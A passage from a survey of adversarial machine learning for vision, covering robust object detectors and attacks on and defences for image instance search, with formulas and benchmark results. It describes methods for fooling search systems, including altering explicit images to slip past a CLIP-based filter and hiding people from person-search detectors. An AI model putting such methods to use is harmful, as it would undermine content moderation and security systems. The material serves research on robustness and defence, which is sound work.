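| KITTI (ε = 1), SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI, SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD (ε = 1), SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD, SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD, LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

The constraints lower clean AP50 by up to 22 points on VOC but by very little on KITTI and LARD. However, the attacks on KITTI and LARD were much fainter. Spread evenly over the image, the attack budget changes each pixel value by about 1.5/255 on VOC, but by only about 0.14/255 on the larger KITTI and LARD images. LipSSD's 20.3% on LARD is therefore poor in absolute terms, even though the ordinary SSD scored only 1.6%.

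On LARD, a similar version of FCOS scored 67.1% under the label attack and 37.4% under the box attack, compared with 16.0% and 2.2% for an ordinary FCOS. Its clean score fell from 96.5% to 88.8%.

### Combining the constraints with adversarial training

Lébé and colleagues also trained SSD and SLipSSD on VOC with MTD, which uses label and box attacks during training. They then tested both detectors with a larger budget, ε = 5, and against four attacks not used in training.

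| Detector | Clean | Label | Box | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points is against the mislabelling attack, one of four attacks not used in training. Against the other three, the constraints added between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and they made the detector slightly worse against the two attacks used in training. The constraints make the defence less dependent on the training attacks, but they don't improve its worst result. An attacker who can choose among all six attacks would leave the ordinary SSD at 15.1% and SLipSSD at 13.2%.

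Batch normalisation had a larger effect. An SSD with batch normalisation layers, also trained with MTD, scored only 46.6% on clean images and 7.5% under the label attack.

### Transformers and pre-trained weights

Lébé and colleagues left out transformer detectors because limiting the sensitivity of self-attention is still an open problem. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its response to a small change can grow with the size of the input, whereas a convolution's sensitivity has one fixed limit for all inputs.

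LipSSD can't start from ordinary pre-trained weights, because they don't satisfy the orthogonality constraint and forcing them to do so would change what the network computes. This probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy on VOC. The constraint also rules out the public adversarially pre-trained backbones that gave Li and colleagues most of their gain in robustness. Lébé and colleagues suggest pre-training a 1-Lipschitz backbone on ImageNet instead. Training LipSSD already takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, although the finished detector runs just as fast.

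## Attacks on instance search

An instance search system outputs a ranked list instead of a label, so the attacker only needs to change the order of the results and has no class boundary to cross.

Suppose the query's descriptor is (1, 0), a true match's is (0.9, 0.436) and that of an unrelated image, the distractor, is (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so their inner products measure similarity. The match scores 0.9 and the distractor 0.6, so the match ranks first.

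Now the attacker alters the query image so that its descriptor moves to (0.6, 0.8). The distractor scores 1 and the match scores 0.89. The match is almost as similar to the query as before, but it now ranks second.

The direction of the move matters as much as its size. A move of the same size in the other direction, to (0.6, −0.8), lowers the scores to 0.19 and −0.28 but leaves the match in first place. Pushing the descriptor to (−1, 0) changes the sign of every similarity and so reverses the whole ranking. A strong enough push away from the query's original descriptor is therefore a reasonable attack even when the attacker knows nothing about the collection.

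An attacker can also alter an image in the collection before the system indexes it. Moving the match to (0.5, 0.866) ranks it below the distractor, and moving the distractor to (0.95, 0.312) ranks it above the match. Someone reusing a protected design would want to alter the query so that a copyright check doesn't find the original. An advertiser would rather alter an image in the collection, because that affects every later search.

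Attacks designed for classification don't fit instance search well. In person re-identification, for example, a network matches pictures of the same person across cameras. It may be trained by classifying the people in its training set, but in use it has to match people it hasn't seen, so its class predictions don't apply to them. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) therefore attacks the distance between images.

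### One perturbation for every query

Most of the well-known attacks on search date from 2018 to 2021. They targeted convolutional networks that many newer systems do not use. Their scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but later attacks use much the same methods.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, computed one perturbation that an attacker can add to any query. They compared three objectives. The first is a classification attack, which groups the training images into clusters and treats each cluster as a class. The second works on pairs and minimises

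$$L(\delta)=\max\left(0,\ \alpha+d(f_{\text{far}},f')-d(f_{\text{near}},f')\right)$$

where $f'$ is the perturbed image's descriptor, $f_{\text{near}}$ belongs to an image from the same cluster, $f_{\text{far}}$ to one from the farthest cluster, and $d$ is the distance between descriptors. The loss reaches zero once the far image is closer than the near one by a margin α. The third objective lowers a score for the whole ranked list, in which the top places count most.

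They tested the perturbations on Oxford5k (about 5,000 photographs) and Paris6k (about 6,400), each with 55 landmark queries. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) in per cent for a ResNet-101 search network. The last two rows come from a later attack on the same network.

| Query | Oxford5k | Paris6k |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.2 | 90.7 |
| Universal perturbation, cluster labels | 68.5 | 79.0 |
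| Universal perturbation, pairs | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| Universal perturbation, whole list | 31.7 | 32.1 |
| Random noise at UAA-GAN's level | 76.3 | 86.5 |
| UAA-GAN | 13.7 | 26.2 |

The classification attack was clearly the weakest, although it did nearly as well as the others on VGG-16, an older network. There it lowered search scores by about 60% on average, compared with about 66% for the whole-list objective. Attacking the whole list instead of pairs added only one to four percentage points to the reduction on any network.

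Image size mattered more. Search systems accept images of many sizes, and a perturbation trained at one fixed size lowered the scores of an AlexNet system by 17%. Training it at random sizes increased the drop to 57%.

How well the attacks transferred depended mostly on the backbone. Perturbations made for one pooling method lowered scores by 35% to 68% when the same backbone used another pooling method, and by 8% to 24% on other backbones.

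Li, Ji and colleagues also searched Google Images with 100 perturbed landmark photographs, and 63% of the original results disappeared. The damage is hard to judge because they gave no figure for random noise, and Google may have replaced some of the results with other good pictures of the same landmark.

### Perturbations from a generator

*Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2019) presents UAA-GAN, which trains a network to produce a different perturbation for each query in a single pass. The training combines three losses. The first keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second rewards images that a discriminator network can't distinguish from real photographs. The third pushes the altered image's descriptor further from the original's, by a set margin, than the descriptor of the most distant true neighbour in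 the batch.

The discriminator makes the noise less conspicuous but does not strengthen the attack. On Oxford5k with a VGG-16 network, mAP was 9.3% with the discriminator and 9.1% without it.

UAA-GAN reduced accuracy even more in person re-identification. On Market-1501, a dataset of 32,688 bounding boxes showing 1,501 people, the mAP of a ResNet-50 system fell from 72.2% to 1.0%. On DukeMTMC-ReID, another standard dataset, it fell from 65.0% to 0.9%. The mAP of MGN, a stronger system that also compares parts of the body, fell to 11.6% on Market-1501 and 4.5% on DukeMTMC-ReID.

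These results depend on a large perturbation budget. UAA-GAN may change each pixel value by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 common in attacks on detectors. Random noise at that level alone lowered the ResNet-50 system to 53.7% on Market-1501. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the target network's architecture could remain a black box. But as described, the generator learns from gradients that pass through the target network, so the attack is white-box unless the attacker trains the generator on a substitute network.

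### A flower that retrieves a tower

The attacks so far make a search fail. Tolias and colleagues wanted a search to succeed with the wrong picture. They start from a carrier image $x_c$, such as a flower, and alter it until its descriptor matches that of a target image $x_t$, such as a tower:

$$\min_x\ \left(1-h(x)^{\top}h(x_t)\right)+\lambda\|x-x_c\|^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the descriptor of $x$, and the second term keeps the picture looking like a flower. With λ = 0, the target image itself would be a perfect solution, but the optimisation starts from the flower and in practice stops at an image that still looks much more like the flower than the tower.

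To use this formula, the attacker must know how the system pools its grid of features into one vector. An attacker who doesn't know this can average the loss over several likely pooling methods, or match the histogram of values in each feature channel. When the histograms match, any pooling method that ignores position gives nearly the same descriptor. Copying the whole feature grid would work for even more pooling methods, but it tends to make parts of the tower visible in the flower.

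To handle an unknown image size, the attacker optimises at several sizes at once. Blurring the image before shrinking it in each step helps, because different programs shrink fine detail differently. When a ResNet-18 system reduced images to 512 pixels, the disguised queries scored 20.7 points below the real ones on RParis without blurring and 11.9 points below with it. (RParis and ROxford are revised versions of Paris6k and Oxford5k with 70 queries each.)

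The attack did not transfer to a different backbone. Flower images optimised for AlexNet and ResNet-18 together scored 6.6% as queries on a VGG-16 system, where the real queries scored 54.0%. Matching a particular descriptor on an unseen network is probably much harder than disrupting one. UAA-GAN perturbations made on VGG-16 lowered the score of a ResNet-101 system on Paris6k from 90.7% to between 32% and 40%.

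Tolias and colleagues proposed the attack as a privacy tool. Someone could check whether a sensitive photograph is already in a search engine's index without uploading it. The attack hides the user's photograph better than it hides the subject of the search, because the provider can see that a picture of a flower returned pictures of a tower. People can also protect photographs they publish by adding noise that keeps a search system from matching them to other pictures of the same thing.

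### Attacking with only the list of results

An outside attacker usually sees neither descriptors nor similarity scores. *QAIR* (Li, Li et al., 2021) presents an attack that uses only the returned images and their order. The attack counts as successful if none of the original top 16 results remains in the new top 16.

That test alone gives the attacker little guidance, since most small changes to the query remove some results but not all. QAIR therefore gives each place in the list a weight, about 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for the second and so on. For each remaining original result, it multiplies the weights of the old and new places, then sums these products. The top result adds 0.25 to the total if it stays first, about 0.016 if it drops to fifth, and nothing if it disappears. The attacker tries a small change, checks whether the total falls, and repeats.

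The attacker uses a surrogate model to choose which changes to try. To train it, the attacker submits an arbitrary image to the target, then submits ten of the results, and continues for two more rounds with ten results from each new query. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 queries. The surrogate learns from the returned rankings to order images as the target does.

With a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and at most 200 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 90.4% of images in a set of eBay products, using 35 queries on average. The share of searches with a correct top result fell from 72.4% to 1.6%, but 83.2% still had a correct match in the top 1,000, down from 96.0%. An automated copyright check might therefore still find a match that a shopper would be unlikely to scroll far enough to see.

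Copying the target model may not be worth the effort. In tests with a simpler loss that counts only the surviving results, attacks using an ordinary ImageNet network had success rates only 2 to 6 points lower than attacks using the copied model. The weighted loss raised success rates by 7 to 32 points.

Li, Li and colleagues report a 98% success rate against Bing Visual Search over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 33 queries on average. An outsider could therefore replace a commercial search engine's top results with few queries in 2021. The new results were not necessarily wrong, because an attack on a photograph of a dog could succeed by returning 16 different pictures of the same breed. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail when a collection has many relevant images, which is normal for a web search engine.

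### CLIP and DINO descriptors

Many newer search systems take their descriptors from large public models such as CLIP or DINO, which learns from images without labels. Two papers from 2025 describe attacks on these systems that push the query's descriptor as far as possible from its original position. Neither attack uses the indexed images.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a budget of 4/255. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) used up to 8/255 on DINOv2, DINO's successor. They first subtracted the average descriptor of a set of images, because otherwise all descriptors can point in roughly the same direction, which makes the similarity between them barely informative. The table gives mAP on the medium-difficulty versions of the tests.

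| Descriptor | ROxford, clean | ROxford, attacked | RParis, clean | RParis, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 47.2 | 1.0 | 74.3 | 2.8 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 36.6 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 4.8 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L) | 74.4 | 1.9 | | |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G) | 72.9 | 7.5 | | |

Better descriptors evidently didn't make the models more robust, although adversarially trained versions of CLIP and DINO lost far less. These scores are lower than those under the universal perturbation of 2018, but this doesn't mean the newer models are more fragile. The newer attacks are much easier because they compute a separate perturbation for each query with full access to the model.

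Attackers can realistically have full access to these models because anyone can download them. A company that adapts one to its own task may be safer, depending on how it adapts the model. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on copies fine-tuned to classify images. The copy with all its parameters retrained kept 92.4% accuracy, while a copy fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, kept 10.4%. They didn't repeat the experiment for search.

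Transfer between public models was rare and irregular. Pulfer and colleagues also say their attack doesn't survive resizing or flipping. This is a limitation because many search systems resize every query, though an attacker could probably reduce it by optimising at several sizes, as the older attacks did.

Search can also filter content by finding the labelled image most similar to a new one and copying its label. Croce and colleagues altered sexually explicit images to resemble 16 harmless ones that weren't in the filter's collection. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the share that a CLIP-based filter classified as explicit fell from 91.6% to 4.2%.

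### Planting an image in the index

CLIP-type models give text and images descriptors in the same space, so a user can search for pictures with a caption. An attacker can therefore target the text as well as the images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that changing one or two characters of a caption lowered the search performance of ordinary CLIP models on COCO.

A planted image can spoil thousands of searches, not just the one that an altered caption would. In 2019, Tolias and colleagues left attacks on indexed images as an open problem. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can turn almost any picture, such as an advertisement, into a "hub" that ranks highly for unrelated queries.

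The attacker collects some typical queries $Q$, averages their descriptors and alters the picture $g$ to match the average:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{f(q)}{\|f(q)\|},\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\left(f(g+\delta),\,c\right)$$

where $f$ gives the descriptor of a caption or a picture. Suppose two unrelated captions have the descriptors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their similarity to each other is only 0.28, but a picture at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to both. It ranks first for both captions unless a genuine match scores above 0.8.

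Zhang and colleagues altered pictures using 100 random captions and a perturbation budget of 16/255. One altered picture ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 COCO captions, while the most common natural hub ranked first for 102. The attacker needs the model and some representative queries but doesn't need to know the other indexed images. An attacker can also use only captions about one subject, such as cars, so that the picture appears mainly in searches for that subject.

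This test used only 5,000 images. A much larger collection would contain closer matches for most captions, so a single hub would probably rank first in a smaller share of searches.

### When a detector runs first

Some search systems index detected regions instead of whole pictures. In person search, a detector finds the people in each video frame, a second network computes a descriptor for each box, and the system compares these descriptors with that of the person being sought. Region-based product search works similarly, with boxes around items such as bags or shoes.

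An attacker can target either the detector or the network that computes descriptors. If the detector misses a person, the second network never computes a descriptor for them, so no query can find them in that frame. Any attack that hides objects from the detector therefore also keeps them out of the search index.

Hiding from a search may be harder than hiding from a detector, because one good frame can be enough to find someone. The adversarial shirt and trousers described earlier hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 96% of frames. At that rate, the detector would still find the wearer in about 35 of the 900 frames in a 30-second video at 30 frames per second, though some of those boxes may show the person from an angle that is hard to match.

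Badly placed boxes could also harm search more than detection scores suggest. A box that AP50 counts as correct can still cut off nearly a third of the object and include background instead, which changes the descriptor. Boxes drawn where there is no object would fill the index with useless descriptors. If the system keeps separate indexes for bags and shoes, a bag labelled as a shoe would go into the wrong index, and a search for bags would miss it.

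Published attacks seem to test the two stages separately. Market-1501, for example, consists of people already cropped from video, so the UAA-GAN results are for an attacker who can alter the crop after successful detection. A real attacker would have to alter the frame or the scene before detection, and the noise would have to remain effective after cropping and resizing.

An attacker who changes the object itself doesn't need to edit any image. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) paste an ordinary sticker on a face or object and search for the position and angle that best fool the model, using only its outputs. Because the sticker's pattern doesn't matter much, printing errors matter less than they do for an adversarial patch. They developed the method for face recognition, where it fooled the model in up to 98% of video frames, and then extended it to image search. This attack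 could be useful against the second stage of a person search system, but the detector would still find the person unless the attacker also optimised the sticker against it.

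## Defences for instance search

Someone defending a search system needs a network whose descriptors stay roughly in place when an attacker alters an image. How far they can safely move depends on the collection. Suppose an attack can shift the query's descriptor by at most $r$. Its distance to the true match $p$ then grows by at most $r$, and its distance to a wrong image $n$ shrinks by at most $r$. The match stays ahead if

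$$d(q,n)-d(q,p)>2r$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images' descriptors and $q$ is the original query. If the match is at a distance of 0.45 and the closest wrong image is at 0.89, no shift below 0.22 can change the top result. A larger collection usually contains closer wrong images, which leaves less room.

### Training on attacked triplets

Many search networks learn from triplets. Each triplet has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that shows the same thing, and a negative $n$ that shows something else. The triplet loss is

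$$L(a,p,n)=\max\left(0,\ d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\gamma\right)$$

It reaches zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by a margin γ that is often 0.2. In adversarial training, the perturbations enter through the images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_a,\delta_p,\delta_n\in S}L(a+\delta_a,\,p+\delta_p,\,n+\delta_n)\right]$$

Perturbing the anchor imitates an attack on the query, and perturbing the other two imitates an attack on the indexed images.

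This direct method tends to fail. Suppose a good but fragile network has distances of 0.4 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, so the loss is zero. A strong attack changes them to 1.1 and 0.3, which raises the loss to 1.0. A network that gives every image the same descriptor has two distances of zero, which no attack can change, so its loss is always 0.2. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network useless, a failure that researchers call collapse.

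### Holding the attack back

The defence in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) avoids collapse by using an attack that ignores the triplet and moves each descriptor as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. The network then trains on the result. The paper describes the gain in robustness as moderate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues later named this method the embedding-shifted triplet (EST) in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021). They explained that it is weak because moving a descriptor in an arbitrary direction can make a difficult triplet easy, so the network learns little from it.

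Their replacement, the anti-collapse triplet (ACT), leaves the anchor unchanged and perturbs the positive and negative until their descriptors are as close together as possible. The network then learns to separate them. Even if the attack succeeds completely, the two distances are equal and the loss is 0.2, which is no higher than a collapsed network's loss.

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, control the attack's strength directly. They define a triplet's hardness as

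$$H=d(a,p)-d(a,n)$$

which lies between −2 and 2. Their attack raises $H$ to a chosen target and stops. With a target of 2, this is the full min-max problem. With a target of 0, the attacked loss is about 0.2, and in their test the network collapsed. They therefore keep the target between −0.2 and 0, and raise it as the training loss falls. This schedule adds little, because a fixed target of −0.1 worked about as well. Zhou and Patel also acknowledge that their good accuracy on clean images comes largely from how they select triplets.

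*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents CA-TRIDE, which perturbs only the anchors in one batch and only the positives and negatives in the next. Concentrating the attack moves each perturbed descriptor further. To prevent collapse, the attack stops when the positives near the anchor are, on average, as far from it as the nearby negatives. Without this rule, only 0.8% of searches had a correct top result.

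The table gives recall@1, the percentage of queries with a correct top result, on clean images and under attack at 8/255. The figure under attack is the lowest from three white-box attacks on the query. One moves the query's descriptor away from its original position, another moves it away from correct images and towards wrong ones, and the third moves it towards the closest wrong image. All the networks are small ResNet-18s.

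| Training | CUB (birds) | Cars | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| EST | 8.5 / 0.0 | 30.7 / 0.7 | 46.0 / 7.2 |
| ACT | 27.5 / 9.4 | 43.4 / 15.3 | 47.5 / 21.2 |
| Controlled hardness | 34.9 / 16.7 | 60.2 / 30.3 | 46.8 / 37.9 |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 / 20.6 | 60.7 / 36.9 | 48.3 / 39.8 |

Of the three datasets, the product dataset is the closest to instance search, because a correct result must show the same product, whereas on CUB any bird of the same species counts. Under attack, CA-TRIDE keeps 82% of its clean recall on the product dataset but only 59% on CUB. Its clean recall on the product dataset is 14.6 points lower than with ordinary training, which would be a large loss for a shop whose customers mostly upload unaltered photographs.

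### A score that rewards collapse

Researchers often summarise these defences with Zhou and colleagues' empirical robustness score, which averages ten attack measurements on a scale from 0 to 100. The score can be badly misleading. The network that collapsed in Zhou and Patel's test scored 29.7 with a recall@1 of 0.8%, while a working network with 38.4% scored 29.6. A collapsed network still earns points because part of the score measures how far an attack can move a descriptor, and its descriptors don't move.

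Tian and colleagues proposed a replacement that measures how much of an attack's intended damage a defence prevents. If an attack that aims for zero recall lowers it from 34.9% to 21.6%, the defence scores 62%. This is easier to interpret, but a poor network that loses no recall would still score 100%, so clean recall must be reported too.

The CA-TRIDE paper also drops the targeted mismatch attack, which makes a query's descriptor match that of an unrelated image, because the attack uses cosine similarity while the networks learn from Euclidean distance. This reason is unconvincing, since the two measures give the same ranking when all descriptors have length 1. The measurement does have another problem, which is that images of different species are only 0.29 apart on average in the paper's CUB network. That implies a cosine similarity of about 0.96 before any attack, so the attack's result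 of 0.97 is weak evidence of success. This small distance also shows that CA-TRIDE leaves the descriptors crowded together, even though it prevents full collapse.

### Person re-identification

Bai and colleagues tried a simpler defence in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*. They made one adversarial copy of every training image and trained a new network on the originals and copies together. On Market-1501, their original ResNet-50 had an mAP of 77.5% on clean images and 0.4% when they perturbed the indexed images by up to 5/255. The new network had an mAP of 76.7% on clean images and 74.1% on perturbed ones.

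Bai and colleagues tested the new network on images made to fool the old one, so the result measures only resistance to transferred attacks. Other undefended networks scored 24% to 29% on the same images, so the retraining did help against transfer. The test doesn't show how the new network would perform against an attack made on it.

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020) addressed this by making new attacks during training, as *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes. One of their attacks separates an altered image from its original, so it needs no second picture of the person. The other pulls the image towards the most dissimilar people. Gong, Huang and Chen (2022) instead used data augmentation to learn features that depend less on colour channels and scale. The 2025 paper still describes research on defending re-identification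 as relatively limited, and argues that defences borrowed from classification suit the task poorly, for the same reason that classification attacks do.

### Recognising places

The most thorough recent test concerns place recognition, in which a robot or car finds its position by searching for photographs of the same place. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two accurate systems built on DINOv2. An attack budget of only 1/255 reduced recall@1 to at most 0.2% on four benchmarks.

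Their defence, ARAFT, starts from the released system and minimises

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}(x')+\left\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\right\|^2$$

where $x$ is a query, $x'$ is its attacked version, $f_\theta$ is the network in training and $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the system's ordinary loss on clean images. The ranking term requires the attacked query to be closer to the least similar photograph of the same place than to five similar photographs of other places. The last term, borrowed from FARE, keeps the attacked descriptor near the original clean one. It should also discourage collapse, because the frozen descriptors are spread out and a single point can't be close to all of them.

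The table gives mean recall@1 over the four benchmarks. Plain adversarial training uses the same attack without the last term and with a simpler ranking loss.

| System and training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
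| BoQ, plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

ARAFT is a better compromise against very faint noise, while plain adversarial training is stronger at 4/255. Kira and colleagues stress that ARAFT loses less than 5 points of clean recall, but this is true only on the validation images they used to choose the model. On the benchmarks, it loses 12 to 14 points on average. The loss also varies a lot by scene. With SuperVLAD, ARAFT lost only 1.6 points on Pitts30k and kept 76.4% recall under attack at 2/255. On Nordland, where photographs differ in season, it lost 17 points and kept 24.7% recall at 2/255 and 3.7% at 4/255.

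The robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. Raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 500 made no difference on the one benchmark where this was tested, and a very large perturbation reduced recall to zero. The defended systems were not tested against black-box attacks.

### Does robustness transfer from classification to search?

The most direct evidence comes from Croce and colleagues, who made CLIP and DINO encoders robust on ImageNet at 4/255 and then used them for search without further training. Of their two training methods, TeCoA uses ImageNet's class labels and FARE doesn't.

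The next table shows the percentage of explicit images that the search-based filter described earlier recognised with each encoder.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| CLIP, TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 |
| CLIP, FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| DINO, ordinary | 86.8 | 12.7 |
| DINO, FARE | 84.4 | 67.1 |

Robustness from classification training therefore carries over to similarity search. TeCoA provides the clearest evidence, because its training rewards only correct classification. It kept 89% of its clean score under attack, though that clean score was much lower than ordinary CLIP's. FARE had the best result overall, probably because it preserves differences between images that share a class label.

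This filter only has to find an image of the right class, which is easier than finding a particular instance. An attack can make an encoder confuse one church with another even if the encoder still classifies both as churches. The landmark searches described earlier are better evidence of how the robust encoders perform in instance search, and there too they lost far less performance than ordinary encoders.

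Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase this robustness, although it did when RetinaNet started from a robust backbone. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on clean images to judge which of two pictures is more like a third. With the FARE version of a convolutional CLIP, accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. They used LoRA and suggest that the task may be easy enough to need only a few robust features. A demanding search task might change the encoder more.

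Ranking-specific training can also make an ordinary backbone robust, as the place recognition results show, but it has to update the early layers. In short trials, Kira and colleagues froze the first four or eight blocks of DINOv2. Average recall@1 under attack was at most 0.15%, compared with 35.4% when they trained every block. The frozen blocks weren't robust to begin with, so this doesn't show that freezing a robust backbone would fail. The result agrees with the finding in classification that early layers matter most.

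No experiment has yet compared the same ranking training started from an ordinary backbone and from a robust one. Adversarially trained detectors benefited from a robust backbone, and search systems plausibly would too, but only by analogy. On current evidence, a defender who can't retrain a search system should use a FARE encoder, and one who can should probably add a ranking loss.

Searching by caption also requires a robust text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* trained one that still retrieved the right picture in almost all of the paper's examples after one or two characters in the caption were changed. The training slightly reduced performance on unaltered captions.

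### Checks outside the descriptor

A search system can also compare the query at several resolutions, so that an attacker has to fool more than one descriptor. This should stop perturbations that work at only one size. But Tolias and colleagues optimised their disguised queries at several sizes, so a prepared attacker could probably get past this defence.

Two different models are harder to evade than one. Croce and colleagues combined their FARE filter with an existing detector of explicit images, whose classifier the attacker didn't know. The pair caught 91.0% of attacked explicit images, compared with 82.8% for the filter alone and 28.2% for the detector alone. However, the pair correctly passed only 9.3% of attacked harmless images, so an attacker could easily cause false alarms. When the attacker had full access to the detector's classifier, the detector's detection rate fell to zero,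 so the pair would probably do worse against a fully informed attacker.

Geometric verification matches small details in the query with those in each top result, and checks whether the matches are consistent with a single change of viewpoint. This should expose an image of a flower altered to retrieve images of a tower, because their details don't correspond. It can't recover a true match that has dropped below the results the system checks. An adaptive attacker would have to forge matching details in a consistent arrangement. This seems much harder than changing one descriptor, although that is inferred from how the check works, not measured.

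Cleaning the query, for example by compressing or denoising it, should remove some fragile adversarial noise. This may help less against an attacker who anticipates it, because JPEG compression lost most of its benefit in object detection once the attacker took it into account.

*Double Down on Defense* (2026) introduces DualShield, a defence for perceptual hashes, which are compact descriptors for finding near-copies of an image. DualShield adds faint noise to a picture before publication to make it a more robust reference. When someone uploads a possible copy, the system applies randomised smoothing to the comparison. The paper tests DualShield on eight hashes against adaptive white-box and black-box attacks. Adding noise before publication suits copyright checks, where the defender controls the original, but it wouldn't help a search for other people's photographs of the same doorway.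 *RetrievalGuard* (2022) offers a provable guarantee for the single nearest result.

Limits on repeated queries are meant to stop attacks such as QAIR, but they would have to be very strict because QAIR needs only a few dozen queries per image. Detecting runs of nearly identical queries might work better, although an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Neither measure affects an attacker who downloads the public encoder that the search system uses and prepares the perturbation offline, because this attacker needs to submit only one query.
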